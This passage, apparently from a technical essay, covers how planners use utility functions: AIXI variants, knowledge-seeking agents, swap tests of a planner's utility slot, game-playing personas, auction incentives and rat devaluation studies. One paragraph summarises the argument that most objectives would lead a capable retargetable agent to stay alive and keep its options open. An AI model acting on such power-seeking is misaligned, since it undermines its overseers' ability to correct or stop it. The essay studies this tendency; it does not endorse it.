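A utility function of percepts can fail too, if there is no limit to how high it can go. The number of coins was an unproblematic utility function in the earlier example, because the tree had six leaves and none was worth more than 10. An agent that considers every computable environment has to consider some that pay out enormous numbers of coins. De Blanc (2009), in *Convergence of Expected Utility For Universal AI*, proved that the expected utility of every policy is then either infinite or undefined. The theorem assumes that the agent gives every computable environment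 a positive probability and that some computable function sets a lower limit on these probabilities. It also assumes that a program can find percepts that guarantee as much utility as one likes. The proof goes as follows:

1. For any number n, a program can search through sequences of percepts until it finds one that guarantees a utility of at least n.
2. Any short program that outputs a huge number can therefore be turned into an environment that fits everything the agent has seen so far and then delivers at least that much utility. The description of the environment is not much longer than the short program.
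3. Consider the largest number that any of the first j programs outputs. As j increases, this number exceeds the values of any given computable function infinitely often.
4. The probabilities of the corresponding environments shrink no faster than a computable function allows. For infinitely many of them, probability times utility is therefore at least 1.
5. A sum with infinitely many terms of at least 1 has no finite value.

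These environments ignore the agent's actions, so they add the same infinite amount to every policy's expected utility, and the planner can't rank the policies. Taking the square root or logarithm of the number of coins doesn't help, because the result is still unbounded. A bounded function such as c/(c + 1), where c is the number of coins, has a finite expected value. But it expresses different preferences, because the second hundred coins add less than 0.005 to the utility.

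An agent with a bounded utility function can still have no best policy. Mennen describes an agent that outputs either a or b at each step, forever. It gets a utility of 1 − 1/n if it outputs its first b at step n, and 0 if it never outputs b. Waiting one more step is always better, so an agent that pursues the highest possible value outputs a forever and gets 0. One remedy is to pick a tiny ε at the start, find a policy whose expected utility is within ε of the upper limit, and follow it from then on.

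The other remedy is to restrict which utility functions the agent accepts. Wyeth and Hutter (2025), in *Value Under Ignorance in Universal Artificial Intelligence*, let AIXI maximise any continuous utility function over histories, and show that an optimal policy then exists. A utility function is continuous if a long enough initial part of any history determines that history's utility to any desired precision. Mennen's example fails this condition, because after a million steps of waiting the agent may still end up with a utility of almost 1 or of 0. A discounted sum of bounded rewards meets it. With finitely many actions and percepts, every continuous utility function is also bounded, so de Blanc's theorem does not apply. Wyeth and Hutter say that their class includes the earlier proposals by Mennen, Bill Hibbard and Laurent Orseau.

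The probabilities that AIXI assigns to the possible next percepts can add up to less than 1, because some programs in its mixture stop producing percepts and no algorithm can identify them all in advance. The original AIXI settled by default how to treat the missing probability, but a user who supplies their own utility function has to decide. One interpretation is that the missing probability is the agent's chance of dying, so the user has to assign utilities to histories that break off. Wyeth and Hutter suggest another interpretation, that the agent doesn't know what happens next, and they then evaluate each policy by the worst continuation.

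The interpretation can change the decision. In one of their examples, the first action always yields a reward of 1. The second yields 2, but half the time the environment stops before giving the reward. The reward at step t has weight 2^(−t). Always taking the first action is worth 1, and always taking the second is worth 2/3 if stopping means death with no further reward. The other interpretation treats stopping as the worst possible continuation, which here is a reward of 1 at every remaining step, because the only possible rewards are 1 and 2. The second policy is then worth 4/3, so the agent should take the risk. If 0 were also a possible reward, the worst continuation would be the same as death and the two interpretations would agree.

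### Several utility functions in one planner

Orseau had designed agents whose utility comes from learning about the world, in place of an external reward. Aslanides, Leike and Hutter (2017), in *Universal Reinforcement Learning Algorithms*, implemented three of these knowledge-seeking agents in a program called AIXIjs, together with a computable relative of AIXI that considers a limited set of environments. The reward-seeking agent's utility at each step is the reward in its latest percept. The three knowledge-seekers use the following functions:

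- Square: minus the probability that the agent's world-model gave to what happened.
- Shannon: minus the logarithm of this probability, so very improbable events score very highly.
- Kullback–Leibler (KL): the reduction in the agent's uncertainty about which environment it is in.

The knowledge-seekers' implementations differ from the reward-seeker's only in the utility function. All four agents plan with a version of Monte Carlo tree search. In the standard experiment, they moved around a maze on a 10 × 10 grid. The reward was −1 for stepping on an empty tile and −10 for hitting a wall. One tile was a dispenser, which looked like any other tile and gave a reward of 100 with probability 0.75 at each step. The planner searched six steps ahead, using 600 simulations per decision. The results are averages over 50 runs.

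The reward-seeker almost stopped exploring after about 150 steps. In one illustrated run, the KL agent found the dispenser early but ignored it and kept exploring, and by step 440 it had discovered more than 90% of the maze. The Square and Shannon agents, which seek improbable events, could get stuck at the dispenser because its rewards were random. The KL agent did not get stuck, because random rewards stop being informative once the agent knows their probability. Aslanides and colleagues report the share of the maze explored for both kinds of agent, but average reward only for the reward-seeker.

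The world-model also affected what the knowledge-seeking agents did. When they knew the maze's layout but not the dispenser's position, the KL agent had nothing left to learn after finding the dispenser and wandered at random. When they also had to learn where the walls were, the KL agent explored far more than the other two. All three utility functions take the agent's beliefs as input, so changing the world-model changes the objective as well as the predictions.

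The planner also needed the range of each utility function, because its selection formula, like UCB1, requires scores on a fixed scale. The environment supplied the reward-seeker's lowest and highest possible reward. For Square, the range is −1 to 0. For KL, it runs from 0 to the agent's initial uncertainty, which is about 6.6 bits if the dispenser is equally likely to be on any of 100 tiles. Shannon has no upper limit, so the programmers had to choose one arbitrarily. The restriction to bounded functions therefore appears in a working program as well as in de Blanc's theorem.

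### Goals as models of a desired result

In *On Goal-Models*, Ngo (2026) doubts that assigning a number to every possible outcome is the best way to describe most goals. Ngo proposes describing a goal as a goal-model, which is like a world-model except that it represents how the agent wants the world to be. Ngo calls goal-models "local but deep" and utility functions "global but shallow". Someone who wants to build a great cathedral has a detailed idea of how its parts should fit together, but may have no idea how much worse one flawed cathedral is than another, or which gamble between them to prefer. A function that can score all possible worlds usually has to rely on simple features, such as the quantity of goods that people consume.

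Ngo compares an agent with such a goal to a rocket that keeps correcting its course towards a target, without calculating how bad it would be to miss by a given distance. Ngo accepts that this works best when the agent is already close to its goal. A school student who wants to run a large company, for example, first has to compare plans by their chances of success. Ngo also calls the idea inchoate, because it is unclear exactly what a world-model is.

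The best reply, from a comment on the post, is that a goal-model and a utility function can describe the same goal in different ways. The commenter compares the goal-model to the source code of a function and the utility function to a table of its outputs. A goal-model often implies at least a partial ranking of outcomes for the situations in which the agent has to act, and a planner could use this ranking as its input. But the planner couldn't decide when the ranking didn't settle a choice that involved chance, such as the one between L and R in the earlier example.

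Another commenter describes a working alternative, the decision transformer, which is a network trained to predict recorded behaviour, such as games played by many different players. A user can specify that the player eventually wins and have the network predict the next move. It contains no utility function, needs little computation and plays reasonably well. However, its predictions can reflect correlation rather than causation, and it doesn't reliably choose the move most likely to lead to a win. Its predictions also depend on its later moves resembling those in the recordings. According to the commenter, fully correcting this last fault amounts to searching the tree of possible futures.

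Ngo's objection is therefore stronger as an account of how people represent their goals than as a case against utility functions in planners. Goal-models may have an advantage in ontological crises, as the first commenter suggests. If part of a goal turns out to refer to something that doesn't exist, the reasons for wanting it may show what to replace it with. De Blanc's translation can't use those reasons, because it only compares the two models' predictions.

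### Universal agents without a world-model

AIXI and its variants choose actions by predicting percepts. Kim and Lee (2026), in *A Model-Free Universal AI*, show that an agent can come close to optimal behaviour without doing so. Their agent, AIQI, predicts its future reward directly:

1. It receives rewards in its percepts, as AIXI does. For a past step, it adds up the discounted rewards over the next H steps and rounds the total down to one of M levels.
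2. It inserts these totals into its record of the past. Since it has to wait H steps to find out a total, it inserts one only every N steps, where N is at least H.
3. From this record, a weighted mixture of predictors estimates the total that would follow each available action.
4. AIQI takes the action with the highest estimate, except that with a small probability τ it chooses at random.

Kim and Lee prove that for any ε above 0, AIQI can be configured so that its expected future reward eventually stays within ε of the best possible, with probability 1. Rewards lie between 0 and 1, and the agent scales the discounted total to the same range. If ε is 0.1 and each step's reward counts 0.9 times as much as the one before, the theorem requires at least 1,000 levels and at most one random choice in 1,000 steps. The agent must also add up rewards over 66 steps and insert a total at most once every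 104 steps. When ε is below 1/4, AIXI does not meet this standard, and neither does any other agent that never acts at random.

The proof assumes that the mixture contains a predictor that is correct about the rewards AIQI will receive. This is a strong assumption, because those rewards depend on AIQI's choices, which depend on the predictors. The known way to satisfy it uses a reflective oracle, a hypothetical device that can answer questions about programs that consult it.

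AIQI has no utility slot, and adding one would not by itself make its objective easy to swap. Suppose it has learned to collect coins in the earlier example. It expects 7 coins from L and 5 from R, but these numbers contain no information about time. If its percepts include the number of minutes, a user could calculate a new reward for each recorded step and retrain the predictors. But the record mostly shows what happened when the agent chose the leaves with the most coins. The new estimates would be about −8.5 minutes for L and −6 for R, although an agent that tried to save time could achieve −2.5 and −1.

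In this case R is better either way, but Kim and Lee prove that this is not guaranteed in general. When AIQI learns from a record that another policy produced, it can choose the actions that would be best if that policy made all later decisions. An AIXI-style agent with a utility slot can keep everything it has learned about its environment and apply a new utility function to its next decision, but AIQI has to act under the new objective long enough to learn the consequences again.

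## Predictable change of behaviour when the utility function is swapped

A user who gives a planner a new utility function expects its next decision to serve that function. The swap test checks this by replacing only the utility function and comparing the behaviour before and after. How much a pass shows depends on the tester's standard for passing, because a program's behaviour can change in response to a new utility function without serving it.

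### Three versions of the swap test

Let U[p(U′)] stand for the expected score, measured by U, of the behaviour that planner p produces with U′ in its slot. The test has three versions, from weakest to strongest:

- Change test: p(U) and p(U′) differ for at least one pair of utility functions.
- Own-setting test: U[p(U)] is at least as high as U[p(U′)] for every pair of functions the tester tries, and higher for at least one pair. No other setting then serves a function better than its own.
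- Prediction test: the planner passes the own-setting test over a broad class of functions, and someone who knows U and the world-model, but has not seen p(U), can say in advance how the behaviour will change.

A planner that passes the own-setting test also passes the change test, because one behaviour can score higher than another only if they differ. The own-setting test requires at least one score to be strictly higher because a program that ignored its slot would produce only ties.

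None of the three is a standard definition. *Parametrically Retargetable Decision-Makers Tend To Seek Power* (Turner and Tadepalli, 2022) gives the nearest published one. It calls a decision procedure retargetable from a set of outcomes A to a set B if a single rearrangement of the utilities turns every case in which the procedure favours A into a case in which it favours B. In the paper's example, Pac-Man can run into a ghost and die, or survive and reach either a cherry or an apple. Suppose the ghost has a utility of 10, the cherry 5 and the apple 0. A procedure that picks the outcome with the highest utility picks the ghost, and swapping the utilities of the ghost and the cherry makes it pick the cherry. It is therefore retargetable from death to fruit. A procedure that always picks the ghost is not, because rearranging the utilities doesn't change its choice.

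This requirement is looser than the own-setting test. A procedure that always picks the worst outcome for its utility function is retargetable too. So is one that picks at random, because it is always more likely to pick one of the two fruits than the single ghost, which leaves no preference for the ghost that swapping utilities would have to reverse. The definition suits Turner and Tadepalli's purpose, which is to count how many utility functions favour each kind of outcome. Of the six ways to assign the utilities 10, 5 and 0 to the three outcomes, only two make death by the ghost the best. They argue that, for the same reason, most objectives would lead a capable and retargetable agent to stay alive and keep its options open.

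*The ground of optimization* calls a system retargetable if a small physical change can make it reliably reach a different target. Changing a few memory cells, for example, can make a robot reliably bring a vase to a new place. No comparably small change will make a ball in a valley roll somewhere else. A tree is in between, because growing leaves of a different shape would require the same genetic change in all its cells. Damage that merely makes the robot behave differently doesn't count as retargeting, though it would pass a test that only checked whether behaviour changed.

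### The cross-score table

A cross-score table shows the results of the own-setting test. Each row is a setting of the slot, and each column is a utility function used to score the resulting behaviour. In the coins-and-minutes example, expectimax with coins in the slot takes L and then the richer leaf, which yields (10, 9) or (4, 8) with equal probability. With minus minutes in the slot, it takes R and then (3, 1).

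| Function in the slot | Score by coins | Score by minus minutes |
|---|---|---|
| Coins | 7 | −8.5 |
| Minus minutes | 3 | −1 |

Only entries in the same column can be compared, since coins and minutes have different units. In coins, 7 is higher than 3, and in minus minutes, −1 is higher than −8.5, so expectimax passes. A positive affine transformation of either function changes the numbers in its column but not which of them is highest.

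Any planner that always finds the best policy passes the own-setting test, provided the functions have different best policies, because p(U′) is one of the policies among which p(U) is the best. But a planner can also pass without being good, because the test only requires p(U) to be the best, by U, of the behaviours that this planner produces under any setting. Suppose a faulty program never considers L, and takes R followed by (5, 6) for coins and R followed by (3, 1) for speed. These behaviours score 5 and 3 by coins, and −6 and −1 by minus minutes. Each score is still highest under its own setting, although a better planner would have earned 7 coins.

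Two functions are a small sample, so a tester can extend the prediction test to mixtures of them. With U = coins − k × minutes, the planner should switch from L to R at k = 8/15, or about 0.53, as calculated earlier. The tester can record this prediction before running the program with k = 0.5 and k = 0.6. A correct planner takes L at 0.5 and R at 0.6, although the two functions are almost the same. A broader class of test functions would include every function that assigns a number to each of the six leaves.

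### Three planners behind one behaviour

Armstrong and Mindermann describe three pairs of planner and reward that are hard cases for the test because they all produce the same policy π, whatever π is. An observer can't distinguish these pairs from behaviour alone, but can do so by swapping the reward. For example, π could be the coin-collecting policy, which chooses L and always prefers the richer leaf.

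The indifferent planner returns the policy π whatever reward it is given, so it fails the change test. Its cross-score table has 7 and −8.5 in both rows, so it also fails the own-setting test. Armstrong and Mindermann pair this planner with a reward of 0 for everything. A tester who measured only how well it scored by that reward would miss both failures, because every policy maximises a constant reward.

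The greedy planner takes the action with the highest immediate reward. Its reward function here is the policy π written as a list, with 1 for the action π prescribes in each state and 0 for any other action. Swapping in the list for another policy ρ makes the planner follow ρ. In the coins-and-minutes example the agent acts twice, so each policy gets the maximum score of 2 under its own list. When the reward functions are limited to such lists, the greedy planner passes both the change test and the own-setting test, and anyone can predict its behaviour by reading the list.

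The greedy planner fails the own-setting test once rewards can come later. Suppose an agent can take one coin now, or wait and receive ten coins at the next step. If its utility function counts coins, the greedy planner takes the one coin. If its utility function instead gives a reward of 1 for waiting, it waits and receives ten. The planner gets more coins with the second function than with the first, so it fails the test over any class that includes both functions.

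The lists also show a limit of the swap test. They work perfectly in the greedy planner's slot, but each list only restates a policy, like the 1-or-0 function of the triviality argument. The agent in the example can face four choices with two options each, so there are sixteen policies and sixteen lists. If a leaf with 12 coins and 20 minutes is added to s3, a user who knows that expectimax has coins in its slot can predict that the agent will switch from L to R to get the 12 coins. The list for π has no entry for the new leaf, so somebody must first decide what the agent should do there.

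A swap test examines the planner, which may work just as well with uninformative utility functions as with informative ones. To find out which kind the planner is using, the tester can keep the function the same and change the world, as with the new leaf.

The anti-greedy planner takes the action with the lowest immediate reward. Its reward function is the negative of the list, giving −1 for the action that π prescribes and 0 for any other, so it too follows π. It passes the change test, because swapping in the negative list for ρ would make it follow ρ. But it receives −1 at every step when any other action would have given 0, so its behaviour is the worst possible under its reward function.

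Armstrong and Mindermann define the negative of any planner p as the planner −p that, given a utility function U, does what p would do given −U. The negative of expectimax has the following cross-score table.

| Function in the slot | Score by coins | Score by minus minutes |
|---|---|---|
| Coins | 1 | −2.5 |
| Minus minutes | 7 | −8.5 |

When the utility function in its slot is the number of coins, this planner collects as few as possible, and when it is minus the number of minutes, the planner takes as long as possible. Both columns therefore have their highest entry in the wrong row, and the planner fails the own-setting test. A tester who knows the sign is reversed can still predict its behaviour as well as that of ordinary expectimax. Many working programs have this form. Route planners, for example, usually take costs as input and minimise them. This kind of failure shows that the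 slot is connected to the behaviour, and putting a minus sign in front of the input is enough to correct it.

### Five personas in one game

Game designers want to know how different kinds of people will play a level, but human testers are slow and expensive. In *Monte-Carlo Tree Search for Persona Based Player Modeling*, Holmgård, Liapis and colleagues (2015) therefore built five artificial players, called personas, for their puzzle game MiniDungeons 2. All five use the same Monte Carlo tree search with the UCB1 selection formula and differ only in the weights of their utility functions.

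In the game, a hero crosses a dungeon to reach the exit. On the way, the hero can kill monsters, collect treasures and use potions to restore health. One monster, the minitaur, always heads straight for the hero, who can stun it for three turns but not kill it. Nothing in the game is random, so the same actions always have the same consequences.

Every persona gets 0.5 for finishing the level and a further reward for moving closer to the exit. The Exit persona has no other aims and loses 0.01 per turn. The Runner differs only in losing 0.02 per turn. The other three also lose 0.01 per turn, but the Monster Killer gets 0.5 for each monster, the Treasure Collector 0.5 for each treasure, and the Survivalist 0.5 for each potion and −1 for dying. Each persona played 10 maps 20 times at each of five time budgets, from 10 milliseconds to 60 seconds per move.

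Holmgård and colleagues tested whether the weights affected individual decisions. They took the games that each persona had played with one second per move, put another persona into every situation that came up, and recorded whether it chose the same action. Different personas agreed on 48% of decisions on average. Two copies of the same persona agreed on only 65%, because the search samples at random. The gap between the two figures was statistically significant and is evidence that the search passes the change test.

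The totals for one second per move show what the personas did over 200 runs each.

| Total over 200 runs | Exit | Runner | Survivalist | Monster Killer | Treasure Collector |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Monsters killed | 761 | 482 | 570 | 969 | 476 |
| Treasures taken | 110 | 57 | 68 | 88 | 203 |
| Potions drunk | 45 | 0 | 70 | 63 | 5 |
| Turns played | 4,116 | 2,263 | 2,831 | 3,907 | 2,513 |
| Deaths | 138 | 195 | 200 | 197 | 199 |

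The Monster Killer killed the most monsters and the Treasure Collector took the most treasure, as expected from their weights. The treasure result is clearer. Per turn, the Treasure Collector took about three times as much treasure as any other persona, while the Monster Killer killed about 16% to 34% more monsters than the other four. The Exit persona killed 761 monsters even though it got no reward for doing so, partly because it lived longer and met more of them.

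The Survivalist, the only persona with a penalty for dying, drank the most potions but was also the only one that died in every run.

### The personas' cross-score table

Multiplying these totals by the weights gives most of a cross-score table. Holmgård and colleagues do not report how close the heroes came to the exit, so the scores below leave out that part of each utility function.

| Weights in the slot | By Exit's weights | By Runner's | By Survivalist's | By Monster Killer's | By Treasure Collector's |
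|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Exit | −10 | −51 | −126 | 370 | 45 |
| Runner | −20 | −43 | −215 | 221 | 8 |
| Survivalist | −28 | −57 | −193 | 257 | 6 |
| Monster Killer | −38 | −77 | −203 | 447 | 6 |
| Treasure Collector | −25 | −50 | −221 | 213 | 77 |

In four of the five columns, the persona's own setting scores highest. In the Survivalist's column, the Exit setting wins easily, and it also wins at each of the other four time budgets. A user who wanted what the Survivalist's weights describe should have used the Exit persona's weights, which don't include death. The missing part of the function probably makes this worse, since the Exit persona finished 62 levels and the Survivalist none.

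Holmgård and colleagues suggest that the Survivalist pursued potions short-sightedly, on maps with too few of them to keep it alive. They also point out that the search's random simulations often provide little information. This may explain why the penalty had no visible effect. If nearly all simulations end in death, the penalty lowers every action's average by about 1 and leaves the ranking of the actions unchanged.

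The Runner's weights are closer to the Exit persona's than those of any other pair, but the two agreed on only 43% or 49% of decisions, depending on whose games supplied the situations. Doubling the penalty per turn reduced the number of finished levels from 62 to 5. The weights help explain this. The reward for finishing offsets the penalty for 25 turns for the Runner and 50 for the Exit persona, and a typical level takes 15 to 30 turns. The Runner also has no penalty for dying, and death stops the turn penalty from accumulating. At one second per move, the Runner's own setting scores highest in its column, but by only about 0.04 per run. Including the missing reward for approaching the exit could reverse that result, and at 10 and 60 seconds the Exit setting is already slightly ahead.

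The utility function and the rules of the game determine what a perfect player would do, and a perfect player with the Survivalist's weights would not die more often than one that is indifferent to death. That forecast fails here because the search is far from perfect. Forecasts about single events that occur often in the search's random games did better. For example, a reward for treasure led to more treasure. To predict the other results, a tester would have needed to know how the planner estimates values, as well as U and the world-model.

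### When another setting serves the function better

The Survivalist's result is not an isolated case. Sorg, Singh and Lewis (2010) deliberately looked for such cases in *Internal Rewards Mitigate Agent Boundedness*. They argue that the designer of a limited agent should often give it a reward function that differs from the designer's own.

In one of their experiments, a simulated bird hunts for worms in three dead-end corridors. When it eats a worm, another appears at the end of one of the other two corridors, but the bird can see a worm only when standing on it. The bird plans many steps ahead. Its world-model treats what it can currently observe as the whole situation, so it has no way to represent which corridors it has just searched. Sorg and colleagues measured the number of worms eaten per step:

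| Agent | Worms eaten per step |
|---|---|
| Planner with a reward for eating | 0.0000086 |
| Agent that moves at random | 0.0060 |
| Planner with a small reward for eating and a large one for actions not taken recently | 0.0745 |
| Planner that keeps track of where the worm might be | 0.1153 |

The planner given the designer's own objective did about 700 times worse than random movement. The altered reward made the bird search the corridors systematically, so it ate far more worms than it did with the designer's objective. In another experiment, the bird could see the worm but could plan only a limited number of steps. There the altered reward stopped helping once the bird could plan eight steps ahead, which was enough to reach a worm from anywhere.

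The same thing happens in Monte Carlo tree search. In *Deep Learning for Reward Design to Improve Monte Carlo Tree Search*, Guo, Singh and colleagues (2016) had a search program play 25 Atari video games, first with the game's score as its reward and then with the score plus a bonus that a neural network had learned from up to 5,000 games. With the bonus, the program's game score was significantly higher in 18 of the 25 games, and more than ten times as high in four. The program simulated 100 continuations before each decision in both cases, but the bonus gave it knowledge from earlier games that those continuations could not supply. Guo and colleagues left out games such as Pong, where the search already achieved the highest possible score.

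A theorem from auction theory suggests that few practical planners pass the own-setting test over a broad class. *Computationally Feasible VCG Mechanisms* (Nisan and Ronen, 2011) studies auctions in which bidders declare how much they value each outcome and an algorithm searches for the outcome with the highest total value. Under Vickrey-Clarke-Groves (VCG) payments, each bidder's payoff rises and falls with the sum of that bidder's true valuation and everyone else's declared valuations. A bidder therefore gains from lying exactly when declaring a false utility function leads the algorithm to an outcome with a higher sum than declaring the true one would. The own-setting test uses the same inequality, with the bidder as the user of the slot.

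If the algorithm always finds the best outcome, no one gains by lying. Nisan and Ronen show what can go wrong otherwise, using a bad algorithm that gives a single item to the second-highest bidder. Alice values the item at $2 million, Bob at $1.7 million and Carol at $1 million. If all three are honest, Bob gets it. If Alice declares $1.5 million instead, she becomes the second-highest bidder and gets the item, which is the better outcome by the true values.

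Nearly every shortcut has this fault, although usually in a less obvious form. Nisan and Ronen prove this for auctions that sell many items at once, where finding the best allocation can take exponentially long. They call an algorithm reasonable if, whenever only one bidder wants an item, that bidder gets it. With VCG payments, every reasonable algorithm that sometimes misses the best allocation gives some bidder a reason to lie. An algorithm can avoid this by always choosing the best allocation from a restricted set, like the faulty program that never considers L. But the theorem implies that such an algorithm will sometimes withhold an item from the only bidder who wants it.

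The theorem is about auctions and does not apply directly to planners for games or robots, but it does suggest that we shouldn't expect a planner that takes shortcuts to pass a strict test over a broad class. A tester can still report how many columns fail and by how much. The MiniDungeons search fails one column in five at one second per move, while the negative of expectimax fails every column in its table.

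### Predicting from the numbers

Some predictions fail because the tester bases them on an objective's name rather than its numbers. Holmgård, Green and colleagues (2018), in *Automated Playtesting with Procedural Personas through MCTS with Evolved Heuristics*, returned to MiniDungeons 2 with 11 maps and a new persona, the Completionist, meant to use or kill as many things as possible. It dealt with 34% of the objects on the maps, while the Treasure Collector dealt with 41%.

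The Completionist's utility function gives 0.7 times the share of objects used plus 0.3 times a measure of closeness to the exit. Holmgård and colleagues explain that a map has 5 to 8 treasures but about 20 objects. One treasure out of six adds about 0.12 to the Treasure Collector's utility, while one object out of 20 adds 0.035 to the Completionist's. The Completionist therefore gains more by heading for the exit. It fell behind by seven percentage points in the share of objects used, which lowered its utility by 0.049. But it reached the exit in every run, while the Treasure Collector ran out of time in 46% of runs, which may well have lowered utility by more than that. The Completionist's own setting could be the best one for its utility function, even though its behaviour doesn't fit its name.

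These personas differed in more than their utility functions, so comparing them does not isolate the effect of the swap. Holmgård and colleagues had used an evolutionary algorithm to find a separate selection formula for each persona, which raised the share of runs that ended at the exit from 9–13% to 54–100%. The proper comparison is between the versions that shared the standard formula. Among those, the Treasure Collector took 17% of the treasure and the others took 5% or 6%. The Monster Killer killed 29% of the monsters, barely more than the Completionist's 28%.

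In *Beyond Playing to Win*, Guerrero-Romero, Louis and Perez-Liebana (2017) varied the planner as well as the objective. They made the function that evaluates game states replaceable in five search programs and gave each program four objectives in 20 games. The programs' performance changed with the objective. With this design, a tester can see whether an objective's effect appears in several planners or is specific to one. Predictions should again rest on the numbers a function assigns more than on its name. For example, the function for exploring a level gives its lowest score to any state in which the game has ended, even if the player has won, so a tester who reads it should predict that the agent will avoid winning.

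Finally, a swap test needs situations in which the best action depends on which utility function is used. Even a perfect planner behaves identically under two functions if the same policy is best for both. On one of the 11 dungeon maps, all four of the later personas reached the exit in every run and played in much the same way. Someone who tested only on that map might conclude that the utility function had no effect on the program.

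## Separating the utility function from the world-model

A swap test changes only the utility function. To show that the utility function and the world-model are separate parts, a tester also has to change the world-model and leave the utility function alone. In the umbrella program, a user can replace U with U′ while the probability of rain stays at 0.6, or enter a new forecast while every outcome keeps its utility.

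| Probability of rain | Take or leave under U | Choice | Take or leave under U′ | Choice |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.4 | 5 or 6 | Leave | 4 or 5.6 | Leave |
| 0.6 | 5 or 4 | Take | 4 or 4.4 | Leave |
| 0.7 | 5 or 3 | Take | 4 or 3.8 | Take |

The walker takes the umbrella under U when the chance of rain is 0.6, and would stop if U were replaced with U′ or if the forecast fell to 0.4. Someone who sees only the change in behaviour can't tell whether the walker minds rain less or thinks it less likely. Bennett (1991), in *How to read minds in behavior*, makes the general point that we can infer what an animal wants from its behaviour only if we know what it thinks, and vice versa.

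The tester can avoid this problem by changing one thing at a time. If the tester shows the walker a new forecast, every decision that depends on rain should change, including whether to water the garden. If the walker comes to enjoy getting wet, the garden decision should stay the same. Separate parts also make new combinations predictable. Someone who knows U′ and hears a forecast of 0.7 can work out that the walker will take the umbrella, without having seen the two together.

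A program that stored only the final scores of the two acts, 5 and 4, would make the same choice in the original case. But each score mixes probability with utility, so a new forecast or a new utility function would mean calculating the scores again from scratch. Separation can also fail in only one direction. The knowledge-seeking agents in AIXIjs had replaceable utility functions, but those functions depended on the agents' beliefs.

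### Devaluing a reward

Psychologists have made both kinds of change in animals, whose "program" nobody can read. Adams and Dickinson (1981), in *Instrumental Responding following Reinforcer Devaluation*, trained hungry rats to press a lever for one type of food and gave them another type whether or not they pressed. The experimenters then gave one group an aversion to the food it had worked for, and a control group an aversion to the free food. When the rats could press the lever again, the first group pressed less than the control group. This happened whether the rats had received the two foods on separate days or alternately within a session.

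No food arrived during this final test, a procedure psychologists call testing in extinction. If pressing had still produced the food, a rat could have learned during the test that pressing now had a nasty result. Without food, it had to combine two things it had learned on different occasions, namely that pressing produces this food and that this food is now bad. A rat that had only learned to press whenever it saw the lever would have carried on as before. The control group rules out the simpler explanation that illness makes rats less active, since later tests showed that the control group's aversion was about as strong.

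Newer experiments often make the comparison within each animal. In *Effect of the reinforcement rate on goal-directed and habitual choices*, rats worked for food pellets and a sucrose solution. The experimenters ran five two-day cycles to devalue the pellets for half the rats and the sucrose for the rest. On one day of each cycle, the rats had 15 minutes with the food being devalued, followed by an injection of lithium chloride, which causes nausea. On the other day, they had the other food and a harmless saline injection.

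### Breaking the link between action and reward

The matching change on the side of belief is contingency degradation. As *The nucleus accumbens as a nexus between values and goals* describes it, an animal learns to press a lever for food, and the experimenter then delivers the same food whether or not the animal presses. The animal presses less. *Action-Outcome Knowledge Dissociates From Behavior in Obsessive-Compulsive Disorder Following Contingency Degradation* gives the usual measure of the link between an action A and an outcome O:

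ΔP = P(O | A) − P(O | not A)

If food follows a press with probability 0.2 and never comes without one, ΔP is 0.2. If free food raises the probability of food without a press to 0.2 as well, ΔP falls to 0. Food still follows a press as often as before and is as good as ever, but pressing no longer makes food more likely.

The two interventions are harder to separate in a rat than in a program. Another common way to devalue a food is to let the animal eat as much of it as it likes, so free food can change either what the animal wants or what it believes, depending on how much it eats.

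*Thalamocortical and corticothalamic pathways differentially contribute to goal-directed behaviors in the rat* used both interventions on the same rats, which could push a lever or a tilting device. The experimenters suppressed either the neurons running from the thalamus to the prefrontal cortex or those running the other way. Rats needed both sets of neurons to adjust when the food's value changed, but only those running from thalamus to cortex to adjust when the causal link changed. The two abilities therefore depend on partly different circuits.

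In 1990 Cecilia Heyes and Anthony Dickinson used the two sensitivities as a test of whether an animal acts on beliefs and desires. As *GOALIATH*, a more recent theory of goal-directed behaviour, summarises the test, an action meets the belief criterion if the agent shows knowledge of how the action relates to the outcome, and the desire criterion if the agent shows some sort of wanting for the outcome. *GOALIATH* suggests that these definitions assume more theory than necessary. The two sensitivities are enough for a tester who only wants to separate a utility function from a world-model, whatever one calls the states behind them.

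Heyes and Dickinson (1995) admit in *Folk Psychology Won't Go Away* that a negative result is ambiguous: the behaviour may not depend on a desire, or the experimenter may have failed to change the desire. Rats that have learned to work for sucrose while hungry, and are then made thirsty instead, change their behaviour only if they have previously consumed the sucrose and food pellets while thirsty. An experimenter who didn't know this would conclude that the rats were insensitive to value, when the experiment had not yet changed the value.

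Heyes and Dickinson also describe a clear failure on the belief side. A pigeon had learned that a small light signals food, and it pecked at the light. The experimenter then withheld food on every trial in which the pigeon pecked. The pecking died out because the light no longer signalled food. Once the pigeon stopped, the food came back, the light became a signal again, and the pecking resumed. The pigeon went through this cycle twice in 40 trials. A planner that wanted food and had an accurate model would have learned to hold back.

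### A change of value that reaches only part of the behaviour

If an animal had a single utility slot, a change in the value of a food should affect every action that leads to it. *Effects of Outcome Devaluation on the Performance of a Heterogeneous Instrumental Chain* (Balleine, Paredes-Olay and Dickinson, 2005) tested this with 16 thirsty rats. To get sucrose, some rats had to pull a chain and then press a lever, and the others had to do the reverse. Immediately after a single session with sucrose, half the rats received an injection of lithium chloride, which causes illness. The other half received it six hours later, too late to connect the illness with the sucrose.

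In a test without reward the next day, the rats injected immediately performed the later action less often than the other group, but the earlier action just as often. In a second experiment, all the rats were injected straight after training. Before the test, half of them tasted the sucrose again and the other half tasted only water. The rats that tasted the sucrose performed the earlier action less often than those given water, but both groups performed the later action equally often.

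Balleine and colleagues conclude that two processes set the value of the sucrose. The action closest to the reward responds to the illness directly. The earlier action depends on a value that the rat updates only by tasting the sucrose and finding it unpleasant. The equivalent in a planner would be two copies of the utility function, only one of which the user had changed. The outdated upper limit in Star1 caused the same kind of error.

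### Habits

Sensitivity to devaluation can also disappear with practice. In a follow-up to the original experiment, *Variations in the Sensitivity of Instrumental Responding to Reinforcer Devaluation* (1982), Adams found that rats that had earned 100 rewards pressed less after devaluation, while rats that had earned 500 did not. The usual explanation is that the well-practised rats had formed a habit, a direct link from the situation to the action, like the one in the one-line umbrella program.

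*Stimulus control of habits* shows how experimenters can tell a habit from a failed devaluation. Rats injected with lithium chloride ate significantly fewer sucrose pellets than those injected with a harmless salt solution, so the pellets had lost value for them. Both groups still pressed equally often when pressing produced no pellets. The rats given lithium chloride pressed less only when pressing produced pellets again.

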